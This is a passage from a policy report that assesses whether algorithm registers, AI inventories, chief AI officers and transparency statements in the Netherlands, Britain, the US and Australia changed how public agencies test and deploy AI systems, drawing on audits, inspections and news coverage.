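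OxRec, introduced seven years earlier, was not on the register during the inspection from January to October 2025. But its formula was in an open scientific journal, and its scores appeared in the reports that went to defendants and judges. The inspectors found 97 published court rulings that mention OxRec, and they concluded that the service was transparent about using such tools. This openness did not expose the fault, which was in the software and not in the published formula. A lawyer who had a client's 13 answers could in principle have recalculated the score and noticed the difference, but apparently nobody did.

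The probation service told the inspectors that it would register its risk algorithms before the end of 2025, and it did. The current version of its entry in the Algorithm Register, *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, is dated 15 December 2025, five months after the inspectors warned the boards of the three organisations.

| Subject | What the register entry told readers | What the inspectors had found |
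|---|---|---|
| Privacy assessment | The service had done one, although the separate field for impact assessments was empty | None covered the risk algorithms, and the one for the whole advice process did not mention them |
| Human judgement | "There is always meaningful human intervention" | A training podcast told staff that their own judgement was as reliable as a coin toss |
| Choice of weights | "Scientifically based" | The weights came from Swedish prisoners of 2001 to 2009, and the software had the wrong one for drugs |
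| Possible discrimination | "Social environment" was among the topics of the questions | Neighbourhood and income are likely stand-ins for ethnicity, and the service had not taken the required safeguards |

The entry did not mention the swapped formulas. The service had corrected the swap that autumn, and readers could see from the entry that it was repeating the Dutch validation of the tool. The omission is still serious, because anyone whose score came from the faulty version would have gathered from the register that the tool was sound. The entry reaches step 1 but not step 2, because it would have misled a careful reader about the privacy assessment. In a letter two months later, the ministry reported that the service had commissioned such an assessment, which suggests that it had not yet finished one.

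The register also contains three nearly identical entries for OxRec, apparently one for each probation organisation, so this single tool adds three to the national total.

The service stopped using OxRec on 12 February 2026, and staff will check one another's advice until it returns. The Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026) attributes the pause to the inspectors' report and conversations with them. The deployment decision therefore changed (step 4), but because of an inspection. Nothing suggests that preparing the register entry led anyone to look at the code.

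Even the inspection was slow to have an effect. Both the service and the ministry knew the first findings in mid-2025. When a member of parliament asked why the tool had stayed in use for so long, the government answered, in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026), that many staff depended on it and needed new working methods first. Earlier public criticism had achieved even less. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck argued that the neighbourhood question could lead to ethnic profiling. A newspaper reported his argument and a member of parliament asked about it, but the minister disagreed, replying that the score selected on socio-economic status and not on ethnicity. The inspectors found that the service had done nothing since to measure or prevent discrimination.

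Seena Fazel, the lead researcher on the Dutch validation study, disputes part of the inspectors' criticism. Fazel told NL Times (2026) that it is wrong to describe the tool as relying on old Swedish data, since the team had revised it for the Dutch population. The inspectors would answer that the revision lowered everyone's score in the same way and left the Swedish weights in place. The dispute doesn't concern the swapped formulas, which the service has repaired.

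Organisations also have to keep their register entries up to date. Nieuwenhuizen and van Vliet (2023) list maintenance as the last step in running a register, lasting until the algorithm's end of life, and note that organisations vary in how much attention they give it. In August 2026, half a year after the pause, the Algorithm Register still listed OxRec as in use by all the Dutch probation organisations.

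### Britain's records

Britain's register consists of forms that public bodies fill in for each tool and publish on GOV.UK under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. According to the Government Digital Service's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*, the standard is mandatory for government departments and for arm's-length bodies (agencies that work at some distance from ministers) that provide front-line services or deal directly with the public. It is only recommended for the rest of the public sector, such as councils and police forces. This is formally a stronger rule than the Dutch promises, but it is government policy rather than statute, the hub mentions no penalty for failing to publish, and departments are still allowed to be vague about details that would help people game a tool.

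The Government Digital Service had published over 70 records by May 2025, the last total on its public roadmap. That summer it began offering public bodies help to map their tools and write records. In December 2025 it announced that departments had published a record for every in-scope tool they had identified by March that year. It said this gave "a full picture" of how central government services use data and algorithms.

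The claim is weaker than it sounds because departments drew up the list of tools themselves. A complete set of records means only that they published everything they had told central government about. A scoring system that nobody remembered in March 2025 would not count as missing. The list was also nine months old by then, and it left out the arm's-length bodies, which run many of the services that people use. By the same standard, the Dutch business agency could have claimed full coverage with its original four algorithms.

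In March 2026 the Government Digital Service completed an evaluation of whether the records increase public understanding of, and trust in, the government's use of algorithms. The roadmap describes the method as an analysis of published records and gives no results beyond "insights" for future work. Studying records can establish whether they are clear and complete, which is step 2, but finding out whether people trust the government more would require asking them. Higher trust also wouldn't show that any department had tested a model more carefully or decided against launching one, because a well-written record could earn trust for a bad tool.

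The British evidence establishes little beyond step 1, and only for central departments, based on their own accounts. The records could still have effects that this evidence misses. For example, an evaluation of trust would not detect a department dropping a tool to avoid describing it.

### Lists that outsiders compile

Independent registers can help find tools that public bodies haven't reported. In Britain the Public Law Project, a legal charity, keeps its own register of automated tools in government, based largely on freedom of information requests. If a tool appears there but not in the official records, it may have been omitted, and people can ask about it by name. But it may also be exempt, retired, or owned by a council that has no duty to publish, so the number of tools missing from the official records doesn't measure how complete they are.

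The Dutch experience suggests that outsiders miss a great deal too. According to Verboeket and van den Brink, researchers have scanned the Dutch public sector for AI three times and found 74 applications in 2019, 165 in 2021 and 266 in 2024. Also in 2024, the Court of Audit, whose questions public bodies have to answer, collected reports of 433 AI systems from central government alone. The researchers' scan also covered municipalities, which accounted for over a third of the applications it found. The definitions may differ, but the Court found far more systems in one part of the public sector than the researchers found in all of it.

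## Did inventories and chief AI officers change AI use in US federal agencies?

Dutch and British public bodies can keep using an AI system that they leave off their registers. US federal agencies have faced stricter rules since 2024, because they must also stop using risky systems that lack safeguards. The US rules should therefore be the most likely to change which systems a government runs. Agencies withdrew a few systems around the deadlines, but they kept many more running by getting extensions or deciding that the rule didn't cover them.

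### An inventory, an officer and a deadline

The inventories are the oldest part of the American rules. In December 2020 President Trump ordered agencies to compile them, and two years later Congress required them by law, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't have to list their uses one by one.

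OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a memorandum known as M-24-10, introduced the stop-use rule in March 2024, under President Biden. It required each agency to appoint a chief AI officer within 60 days. By 1 December 2024, agencies had to apply the safeguards to every AI use that affected people's rights or safety, or end that use. The safeguards included testing, impact assessment and independent review similar to those in the current rules.

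In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced this memo with M-25-21, which contains the American rules that the imaginary benefits office would face. The new memo kept the officers, the inventories and most of the safeguards, and merged the rights and safety categories into a single "high-impact" category. It also changed details that matter more for deployment.

| | 2024 memo (M-24-10) | 2025 memo (M-25-21) |
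|---|---|---|
| Deadline for systems already in use | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |
| Extensions | Up to a year, if OMB agreed | None |
| Who can waive a safeguard | The chief AI officer, in writing | The chief AI officer, in writing |
| Who can decide that a use on the list of presumed risky ones isn't risky | Only the chief AI officer, after a written risk assessment | "An appropriate agency official", who notifies the chief AI officer in writing |
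| Pilots | No general exemption | Exempt if small, short and certified by the chief AI officer |
| Telling people that AI contributed to a decision against them | Required for uses that affect rights | Not required |

Neither memo sets a penalty for an agency that keeps using a non-compliant system. The 2024 memo also states that it creates no rights for the public, so someone harmed by such a system presumably could not sue under it.

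### The first inventories

Agencies were slow to take their AI inventories seriously. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) covers 23 large civilian agencies, 20 of which reported about 1,200 current and planned uses. Only five of the 20 gave complete information on every use, and two had listed uses that they later decided weren't AI.

The 2020 order already had a kind of stop-use rule, which expected agencies to bring each AI application into line with the order's principles or retire it. GAO found that at least six agencies, including Homeland Security and the health department, still needed to make a plan for doing so. By mid-2024 none of the six had satisfied GAO. These agencies had gone more than three years without producing even the plans, which is a reason to think the 2024 memo's fixed date was an improvement.

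### How much of the growth is more AI

Federal agencies reported 3,611 AI uses for 2025 and rated 445 of them high-impact. More than 200 of the high-impact uses belong to Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former soldiers, according to Smith (2026) in *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption*. The number of agencies is uncertain. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports that 56 agencies submitted inventories, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), an analysis of three years of inventories, reports that 41 documented uses. The other 15 probably submitted inventories that listed no uses.

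OMB published two totals for 2024. The *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) showed 1,757 uses at 37 agencies on 17 December, the day after the filing deadline. By 23 January 2025 OMB had added the late filers, and the total was 2,133 uses at 41 agencies. The Justice, Education and Transportation departments, which had not published in December, account for 360 of the 376 added uses. Government Executive compared 2025 with the December total and reported growth of 105%. Brookings used the January total and got 69%, which is the fairer figure because both that total and the 2025 list include the Justice Department.

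Some of that 69% growth comes from better reporting. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, but a spokeswoman said its actual use had not changed much and attributed the jump to research projects it had previously left out, according to *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* (FedScoop, a government technology news site). Without NASA, the growth falls to about 51%. A year earlier, NASA and the Energy Department had reported fewer uses, and officials told GAO this was because of a clearer definition of research. Totals also swung in earlier years, probably by more than actual use did. GAO counted about 1,200 uses for 2022, and the White House's next consolidated list had 710 (FedScoop, 2024).

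Some of the growth is surely real. At 11 agencies that GAO examined, uses of generative AI, which produces content such as text and images, rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. A change of definition can't explain a ninefold rise in such a new technology. The inventories are also incomplete. Agencies no longer have to report each use of off-the-shelf software, and Brookings notes that the inventories omit any AI brought in by the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team.

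### Extensions for nine in ten

An agency that couldn't meet the 1 December 2024 deadline could ask OMB for up to a year more. By mid-December agencies had identified 227 uses that affected rights or safety, and OMB had granted extensions for 206 of them. These figures come from *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* (2024), a page by the CIO Council, which brings together federal chief information officers. The page mentions no withdrawals.

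OMB considered why the agency was late, what it was doing about the risks in the meantime, and whether switching the system off would interrupt a critical service. The last concern is sensible, but it means that the more an agency depends on a system, the stronger its case for running it without the full safeguards. The systems agencies depend on most may well be the ones that affect the most people.

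The typical system with an extension had some safeguards but lacked others. Agencies reported impact assessments for more than 80% of the 227 uses and independent evaluations for more than 70%, according to the CIO Council's *AI in Action* (2024), so at least 160 uses must have had both an impact assessment and an extension. These figures are the agencies' own, and some assessments may have been thin. Gizmodo's *Federal Agencies Lack Critical Information About Some of Their Riskiest AI Systems* found that suppliers had built more than half of the 227 systems entirely, and that agencies reported missing documentation for at least 25 of them, which makes those systems hard to assess.

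The 206 figure also predates the Justice Department's filing, which added another 124 uses affecting rights or safety.

The extensions would have run out by the end of 2025. Before then, OMB replaced the memo and set a new 365-day deadline. A system already in use when OMB announced the stop-use rule in March 2024 could therefore operate without full safeguards until April 2026 and still comply.

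### What happened at the April 2026 deadline

For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to meet the 3 April 2026 deadline and compared their answers with their published inventories. Some of the results appear below.

| Agency | What it did |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in all nine safeguard fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
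| Labor | Said it had paused or discontinued any use that fell short, without giving a number |
| NASA | Said it had removed uses that fell short, but kept its one high-impact use although nobody had finished the independent review |
| State | Retired one high-impact pilot, and gave no information about appeals for its other two high-impact uses |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled a records system as not high-impact, while its one deployed high-impact use still lacked some safeguards |
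| Energy | Relabelled two Microsoft Copilot tools as not high-impact |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health, Commerce, Transportation | Posted no update |

According to their own inventories, NASA and the Environmental Protection Agency were still running a high-impact system without all the safeguards after the date when OMB's rule required them to stop.

Homeland Security retired four uses when it updated its inventory in July, more than three months late, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) retired the "Hurricane Score", which it had used since February 2019 to rate, from one to five, how likely a person was to abscond while their immigration case was pending. ICE also retired a tool for screening job applicants' CVs that was only a few months old. The Coast Guard retired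 a system for spotting people in distress in the water, and the border agency retired a programming aid that it had not rated high-impact.

The stop-use rule was meant for systems like the Hurricane Score, and the score's retirement is a change in deployment (step 4 on the five-step scale). But Homeland Security didn't say why it retired the score. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that it had not helped ICE as intended. ICE might also have dropped it because the paperwork would have been embarrassing, or because its policy on whom to detain had changed.

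Agencies that gave figures withdrew at least eight high-impact uses around the deadline: four at Veterans Affairs, three at Homeland Security and one at State. That is less than 2% of the 445. The true number is probably higher, since Labor and NASA gave no figures and several departments had posted nothing by April.

Agencies also retire software for ordinary reasons. In 2024 the health department (HHS) listed 16 of its 271 uses as retired. Only four of the 271 affected rights or safety, so at least 12 of those retirements had nothing to do with the stop-use rule. Roughly 9% of uses in the 2025 inventory were listed as retired, so eight withdrawals out of 445, about 2%, would be unremarkable even without the stop-use rule.

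The Veterans Affairs case is a better argument for the stop-use rule than the withdrawals are. The rule can succeed even if no system is stopped, provided agencies add the safeguards to keep using their systems. When Brookings analysed the 2025 inventories, more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Agencies had filed most of those entries before the April deadline, so the missing information didn't yet break the rule. Veterans Affairs then completed every field for 90 uses, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast examinations.

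If staff tested and monitored those 90 tools because of the deadline, the change in internal checks (step 3) matters more than the eight withdrawals, given its scale. But the department's 2024 inventory gave more detail on its safeguards than the original 2025 one, so staff may only have written down what they were already doing. They may also have completed the forms without doing the checks. Only someone with access to the files could tell, and few outsiders have that access apart from GAO and the agencies' own inspectors general.

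### Leaving the category instead of leaving service

The safeguards apply only to uses that the agency itself classifies as high-impact. An agency that doesn't want to do the work they require can avoid it more easily by not classifying a use as high-impact than by switching the system off.

Most agencies did not widely abuse their discretion over which AI uses count as high-impact. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses by name across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those classed as affecting rights or safety in 2024, agencies kept 175 in the high-impact category in 2025 and took out 32, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. They moved eight other uses into the category. For more than half of the 32, the agency said the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. The 2025 inventory also lists 110 uses in a separate category, for those that the Office of Management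 and Budget (OMB) presumes to be high-impact but the agency has decided are not.

The Trump administration's memo changed who applies the "principal basis" test. This matters more than the test itself, which critics have concentrated on and Wirtschafter calls extremely narrow, because OMB had used the same words in its 2024 definitions. In 2024, only the chief AI officer could exempt a use on the presumed list, and the officer could not delegate the decision and had to report it to OMB within 30 days with evidence. Since 2025, another official can grant the exemption, possibly the one who wants the system.

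In Homeland Security's July update, two agencies relabelled AI tools and deleted the safeguard information recorded for them. The border agency decided that a tool that lets travellers verify their identity on a phone wasn't high-impact after all, gave no reason, and erased the safeguard fields it had filled in. ICE moved its licence-plate reader, operational since September 2025, back to the "pilot" stage, which can qualify for an exemption, and deleted its safeguard fields too. There is no evidence on whether officers now use the reader any less. In the same update, however, the airport security agency moved a screening tool into the high-impact category.

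In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, advised departments that AI for evaluating job applicants is usually not high-impact. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026) quotes OPM's reasoning that AI generally isn't the principal basis for a decision if an official "independently reviews supporting data" and evaluates the logic before adopting the result. OPM's chief information officer said agencies had been "overly cautious". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, replied that a tool which summarises and recommends candidates will pretty clearly have a large influence on who gets the job, but avoids the safeguards for high-impact AI.

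Anex-Ries seems to have the stronger argument, because OPM's holds only where officials have time to check the data as well as the recommendation. Two months later, an IT official at the Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). The official wasn't talking about hiring in particular, but if staff can't do the independent review, the reason for the exemption disappears, and the process doesn't require anyone to notice.

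### The Small Business Administration

The Small Business Administration (SBA), which backs loans to small firms, has had the most attention from auditors. It published no inventory until March 2026, more than five years after the executive order, although it had used machine learning since at least 2021 to prevent fraud in pandemic loan programmes. GAO reported on this in May 2026, and FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds* summarises the findings.

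The agency did have an internal list from 2024 with 21 uses. Officials told GAO that as of March 2025, every use on it had been decommissioned, paused or never deployed. They said the pause was to check the uses against the new president's executive orders and to allow for any new priorities of the incoming chief information and chief AI officers.

This is the most sweeping change in deployment that any of these agencies reported. It happened before the 2025 memo came out and where no public list existed, so the public inventory can't have caused it. The cause was apparently a change of president and senior officials. A named official may therefore have had some influence, but by bringing new priorities rather than by being accountable for the old systems.

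In January 2026 the SBA signed a $300,000 contract with the data company Palantir for a fraud-prevention pilot. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that in September the agency's inspector general found the pilot missing from the inventory. The model could flag loans as possibly fraudulent, a use on OMB's presumed high-impact list. SBA managers said that the pilot didn't qualify as high-impact, but the inspector general disagreed. The inspector general also found that the agency had no process for identifying high-impact uses and had not convened its AI governance board.

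The managers could perhaps have asked the chief AI officer for the pilot exemption, but the inventory covers pilots too. Classifying the model as not high-impact was simpler. The SBA had been among the agencies that identified no high-impact uses when FedScoop checked compliance in April, so on paper it had nothing to fix.

At the SBA, GAO and the inspector general did the checking that the inventory is supposed to let the public do. The agency accepted the recommendations of both. The inspector general will close its six recommendations once managers show evidence that they have carried them out, which is a stricter test than updating a web page.

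### What a chief AI officer can refuse

The chief AI officer's power to stop a bad system is mostly indirect. An officer can hold up a system that lacks a safeguard by refusing a waiver, declining to certify a pilot, or overruling a colleague and declaring a use high-impact. But once the paperwork is complete, OMB gives the decision to whoever accepts the risk, and encourages agencies to choose an official who answers for the "mission outcome" of that use. At the benefits office this would be the head of fraud investigations, who probably asked for the model. The independent reviewer's comments go to that person, who may accept the risk despite any objections.

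The 2024 memo gave the officer a somewhat larger role. As well as deciding exemptions, the officer had to set up controls to stop the agency using non-compliant AI, partly by helping the officials who grant "authorizations to operate", the security approval that government software needs before it goes live. This tied the safeguards to an existing approval that project teams couldn't easily avoid. The 2025 memo treats the AI approval and the security approval as separate processes.

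Both administrations also asked the officers who police AI to promote it. Biden's OMB told them to remove barriers to AI and to advocate its benefits inside the agency and to the public. Trump's OMB says the officer will "champion their agency's AI goals", in a memo whose title begins with "accelerating". Combining the jobs may help officers hear about projects earlier, if project teams see them as allies. But refusing a launch works against the officer's job of promoting AI. Research on accountability suggests that people who know the views of those they answer to tend to drift towards them, and officers under either memo know that the leadership wants more AI.

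Many chief AI officers may have another full-time job. Both memos let an agency give the title to its chief information officer or chief data officer, provided that person has significant expertise in AI. The SBA's chief information officer is also its chief AI officer, and took over after several people had held the information post in the early months of the second Trump administration. A new official inherits systems that predecessors approved. Having no past decisions to defend may help, but a newcomer also needs time to find out what systems are in use.

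There is little public information about how chief AI officers use their powers. In one of the few documented cases, the Energy Department's officer waived independent review for a document-search tool at the Los Alamos laboratory, even though the department had classified the tool as not high-impact and it therefore didn't need a waiver. The inventories may omit projects that officers blocked early, so the lack of recorded refusals is only weak evidence that there have been none.

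## What did Australia's accountable officials and AI transparency statements achieve?

Australia's rules are milder than the American ones because they have no stop-use rule and don't require agencies to publish a list of their AI systems. The federal policy that took effect on 1 September 2024 required each agency to name an accountable official within 90 days and publish a transparency statement by 28 February 2025. Most agencies appear to have done both, but many of the statements contain very little information, and auditors have found gaps in the underlying records. No study or audit so far appears to show that the policy changed a deployment.

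### One official and one web page

The policy binds federal departments and agencies that are legally part of the government. It only encourages separate corporate bodies to take part, and it exempts the defence portfolio and the intelligence agencies.

Under the first version, the accountable official was responsible for the agency's compliance with the policy but not for its AI. If the benefits office had named its chief information officer, she would have had to make sure the statement was published online, tell the DTA about any new high-risk use and take part in cross-government meetings. If the fraud model had wrongly flagged thousands of claimants, the policy would not have made her responsible unless the office had chosen to add that duty. Psychologists find that people feel accountable partly because others can trace an action to them, and under this policy others could trace the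 paperwork to her but not the model.

Agencies also face little penalty for ignoring the policy. *AI Transparency in Practice* (Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair, 2026) points out that the policy sets no consequences for a breach, and that Australian courts have traditionally been reluctant to give people a remedy when an agency breaks a policy rather than a law. The accountable official does not face personal liability comparable to that of some bank managers.

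The transparency statement had to classify the agency's AI use, describe its safeguards, and identify any use where the public may deal directly with AI, or be significantly affected by it, without human review.

### A search for the statements

In August 2025, six months after the deadline, Weatherall and her co-authors at a national research centre on automated decision-making began checking whether agencies had published their statements, whether an ordinary person could find them and whether they were informative. They could not find a public list of the agencies covered by the policy, so they started from a list of federal bodies that the information commissioner's office gave them and matched 198 of these to websites.

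They then wrote code to run repeated Google searches across government sites, roughly what a technically minded citizen might try. Next they searched each body's own website, with code and by hand. After they published early results in October, the DTA sent them its own list, and they added ten bodies as a result. They ended up with 110 statements, which one team member read and coded. Very few were linked from the menu that appears on every page of a site, where the DTA recommends putting the link.

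The researchers set aside companies, courts, defence and intelligence bodies, and any body that another body's statement might cover. That left 30 bodies that the policy might bind and for which they found no statement. These included the Reserve Bank, the Human Rights Commission and the agency that runs the national disability insurance scheme.

Some of the 30 are probably not breaches. *Public service struggles with AI transparency reporting* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the DTA considers several of them outside the policy. This is plausible because the policy only encourages corporate bodies to comply, and that legal category probably includes the Reserve Bank. A search can also miss a page that exists. The researchers did not find the Bureau of Meteorology's statement in October but found it in November, probably because the bureau had just replaced its website.

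### What a reader could learn

Fourteen of the 110 bodies stated that they did not use AI, and the researchers couldn't tell whether another five did. The online safety regulator, for example, wrote that it "may employ AI across various corporate and enabling functions", which could describe a current practice or a plan. The federal police wrote of exploring ways to "enrich data", which the researchers note could mean removing noise from a recording or predicting who will commit a crime.

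Nineteen statements repeated or paraphrased the DTA's wording on contact with the public. In a typical one, the Treasury says it does not use AI in ways that people may "directly interact with or be significantly impacted by without human intervention". This could mean that the public never encounters the Treasury's AI, that some people do but the impact is small, or that the impact is large but a person is involved somewhere. The benefits office could truthfully publish the same sentence about its fraud score, since an investigator looks at each flagged claim.

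Weatherall and colleagues blame the standard for this because it combines three questions into one. The 19 bodies complied with the standard on this point, so stricter enforcement of the same wording would produce more statements like the Treasury's. The researchers therefore recommend asking the three questions separately.

The statements also didn't always identify the accountable official, and 18 of the 110 (16%) gave the public no way to know who it was. Eleven of these didn't record that the body had appointed one, and eight of those eleven bodies were using AI. The other seven mentioned an official but gave no role or contact details. Some of the 18 bodies may have emailed the name to the DTA but left it out of the statement. By contrast, the Australian Research Council, which funds academic research, published its official's name, phone number and email address.

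Fourteen statements did not address human oversight, and seven of those came from bodies that used AI. Other statements promised details after a pilot ended, although the standard makes no exception for pilots.

Some statements were much better. IP Australia, the patents and trade marks office, explained that it has a fully automated tool for checking trade marks that deals directly with the public. An applicant could act on that information, for example by asking for a person to check the result. IP Australia's statement reaches step 2 of the five-step scale, a filing that informs its readers, while the 19 that copied the standard mostly stop at step 1.

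### Full compliance, according to the agency

The DTA's list held 92 bodies, and the researchers understood that the DTA considered all of them bound by the policy and compliant with it. One was the Australian National Preventive Health Agency, which ceased operations in 2014, according to the government's directory. The researchers found no website or statement for it. The list they received contained no links, and opening a link for each body would have exposed the mistake.

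Five other entries were parliamentary departments and offices, which the researchers thought were outside the policy because it applied to the executive. The list also omitted 23 bodies that had published statements. A few, such as the veterans' affairs department, were exempt and had volunteered, but the researchers thought the policy bound most of the 23. If they are right, the DTA used the wrong denominator and miscounted one of the successes, so its 100% was not a reliable measure of coverage.

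On 31 March 2026, seven weeks after the study came out, the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) published a central list of statements, as the researchers had first recommended. It announced that all 94 agencies subject to the standard had met their publishing obligations and that 20 more had published voluntarily. Anyone can now check this claim by opening the statements, which makes it stronger than the private one from November, but it covers only whether a statement exists. The DTA's acting deputy head for strategy, Lauren Mills, said the agency was working on the quality of the statements and on ensuring that agencies update them. The announcement mentions no consequence for agencies that fail to update their statements.

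### What auditors found in the Tax Office

A transparency statement can be clear and still leave out most of what an agency does, so checking one requires looking at the agency's files. The Australian National Audit Office examined files at the Tax Office and published its report, *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* (2025), four days before the deadline for transparency statements.

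In May 2024 the Tax Office was using 43 AI models built by its own staff, mostly to estimate the risk that a taxpayer's claim broke the rules. Thirteen triggered some action automatically, including seven that selected cases for compliance action, much as the benefits office's score does. The office's own rules required an ethics assessment for such models, but by August 2024, 74% of them, or about 32 models, had no completed assessment. The office had also set up a panel in 2021 to resolve difficult questions of data ethics, but it had never met as of April 2024.

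The Tax Office didn't have a complete inventory either. In September 2024 it told the auditors that it had no AI beyond what it had already listed. A month later it told a parliamentary committee that it had also used AI, starting in 2016, to search 36 million documents for people and companies of interest. It had retired the original models, but in January 2025 it added that it was using commercial software containing AI to extract intelligence from large volumes of data. Any transparency statement based on the September list would have been wrong, even if its author had been honest.

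The auditors rated the Tax Office's arrangements "partly effective" and made seven recommendations, all of which the office accepted. They focused on July 2022 to June 2024, before the 2024 policy existed, so the gaps they found can't fairly be counted as failures of that policy. The office named its accountable official only in November 2024. The audit is more useful as a baseline. A later audit could check whether the share of models without an ethics assessment has fallen, using a starting figure that the office did not choose itself.

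Even then, the improvement might have come without the policy, because agencies were already writing their own AI rules before the government told them to name accountable officials. In an earlier round of financial audits, the same audit office found that the number of federal bodies using AI rose from 27 in 2022–23 to 56 in 2023–24, and the share of those bodies with an internal AI policy rose from 44% to 64%.

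The Tax Office gave the accountable role to its chief data officer, who also heads the division carrying out the office's AI strategy. The chief data officer is responsible for two of the office's main risks, that it will misuse data and that it will get too little value from it. American chief AI officers face a similar conflict because they have to both promote and police AI. The Tax Office's arrangement at least gives the role to somebody who knows the models.

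Poole (2026), a deputy chief executive of the DTA, told the chairs of agencies' audit committees that the Tax Office was in many ways ahead of most agencies, because its arrangements were mature enough to audit. She saw the lesson as the gap between having a framework and having evidence that it works. If she is right that the Tax Office is ahead, equally thorough audits of the other agencies would probably find worse problems.

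Few agencies will get an audit soon. The Tax Office audit cost about A$893,000. At that price, auditing all 94 agencies would cost roughly A$84 million, although audits of small agencies would cost less. The government has given the Digital Transformation Agency A$7.7 million over four years to strengthen AI governance and set up a review committee, according to a Department of Finance briefing.

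### Ten registers in New South Wales

The state of New South Wales has its own AI rules, including a framework that agencies must use to assess their AI projects. State auditors examined ten agencies that used AI heavily or stood to gain most from it. The Audit Office of NSW's *Internal controls and governance 2026* (2026) reports that all ten had an AI register. Six registers listed all of the agency's AI use, and four listed only the uses that the agency had assessed under the state's framework. The auditors had recommended complete inventories the year before.

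A register that lists only assessed systems can't be used to find unassessed ones. If an agency runs 40 AI systems and lists only the 25 it has assessed, a manager reading the register could conclude that the agency has assessed everything, and the other 15 could go unquestioned. The four agencies may have few unassessed systems, but their registers can't be used to check.

The auditors also looked at 15 projects, and agencies had applied the framework to 13 of them. The other two had begun before the framework existed, but the auditors want them assessed too because it applies for as long as a system is in use. Four of the 15 had no cyber security risk assessment. If the auditors picked the projects from the registers, 13 out of 15 would overstate how often agencies applied the framework, because some registers left out unassessed systems by design.

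The auditors then counted how many of the ten agencies had adapted each part of their management to AI:

| Part of the agency's management | Agencies that had adapted it to AI |
|---|---|
| Accountability, usually through an overall owner for AI | 10 |
| Staff training | 8 |
| Risk management | 5 |
| IT policies, such as extra testing before and after launch | 4 |
| Procurement (not mandatory in the state) | 1 |

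Every agency had decided who was responsible for AI, but only half had adjusted how they manage risk, and fewer had changed how they test. New tests require money and skilled staff, whereas an agency can name an official with one decision. The officials may still make the other changes, but the figures are evidence against the idea that better checks (step 3) follow quickly once an agency names someone.

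### Did any deployment change?

None of this work identifies an AI system that an Australian agency altered, delayed or withdrew because it had to name an official or publish a statement. Weatherall and colleagues read only public documents, so they could not have seen a project that an agency dropped in private. The 14 bodies that reported no AI might include one that gave up a tool to avoid describing it, or they might equally be small bodies that never had one.

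The Tax Office retired its original document-processing models, but the auditors don't connect this with any rule. They asked the office to complete ethics assessments for the roughly 32 models that lacked them, without recommending that it suspend those models in the meantime. This is much more lenient than the American stop-use rule.

Some agencies' transparency statements include a power to refuse AI tools. The Department of Finance says it won't approve AI that still carries a medium or high risk after safeguards, and that it defers deployment when the remaining risk is unclear. This is stricter than anything in the federal policy. The statement includes no example of a tool the department turned down, so an outsider can't tell whether the rule has ever stopped one.

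The media regulator's statement is similar. ANU Cybernetics' *Timeline*, an Australian National University tracker that checks the statements daily, had logged 436 changes by June 2026. In one of them, the regulator rewrote its statement to add that it can restrict, pause or stop the use of an AI system. Again, there is no sign that it has done so.

The tracker also shows agencies reporting more AI use. Austrade, the trade promotion agency, previously reported that only a limited number of staff were trying Microsoft's Copilot assistant. In its newer statement, it reports that all staff have access once they complete training. The training requirement is a safeguard, but Austrade doesn't attribute it to the duty to publish. The statements seem to have recorded decisions about AI more often than they influenced them.

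The government wanted the public to trust its use of AI, and it asked accountable officials to balance managing risks against encouraging innovation. Stopping systems was never the policy's main purpose, so an agency that publishes a good statement and then doubles its use of AI has done what the government hoped.

### A named owner for each use

Version 2.0 of the policy took effect on 15 December 2025 and moved responsibility closer to the systems themselves.

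| | First version (September 2024) | Version 2.0 (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers for an AI use | Nobody, unless the agency decided otherwise | A named use case owner, if the use is in scope |
| List of uses | None | An internal register, which goes to the DTA every six months |
| Before launch | No required assessment | A finished impact assessment, with the agreed safeguards in place |
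| High-risk uses | An email to the DTA | An email to the DTA, oversight by a board or senior executive, and a review at least once a year |
| What the public sees | The transparency statement | The transparency statement |

The third row matters most for deployment because it contains the federal policy's first launch condition. The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment* requires agencies to start the assessment while they are designing the system and finish it before launch. Starting during design also means people do the work when they are more likely to look for faults than to defend a choice they have already made.

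The condition depends heavily on the agency's own judgement, because the agency decides whether a use is in scope, rates the risk and chooses the safeguards. The agency can also split the owner's role between several posts and let the owner delegate the work. It emails the DTA about a high-risk use after deciding to deploy it, which is too late to influence that decision, and the DTA says the email isn't meant to prevent the use.

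Sending the registers to the DTA may be more useful than the email. Each entry records whether a use is at the "discover", "operate" or "retire" stage. By comparing successive registers, the DTA could count how many uses agencies dropped before launch and how many they retired. It would still need to ask why, but these regular counts could reveal a change in deployment (step 4).

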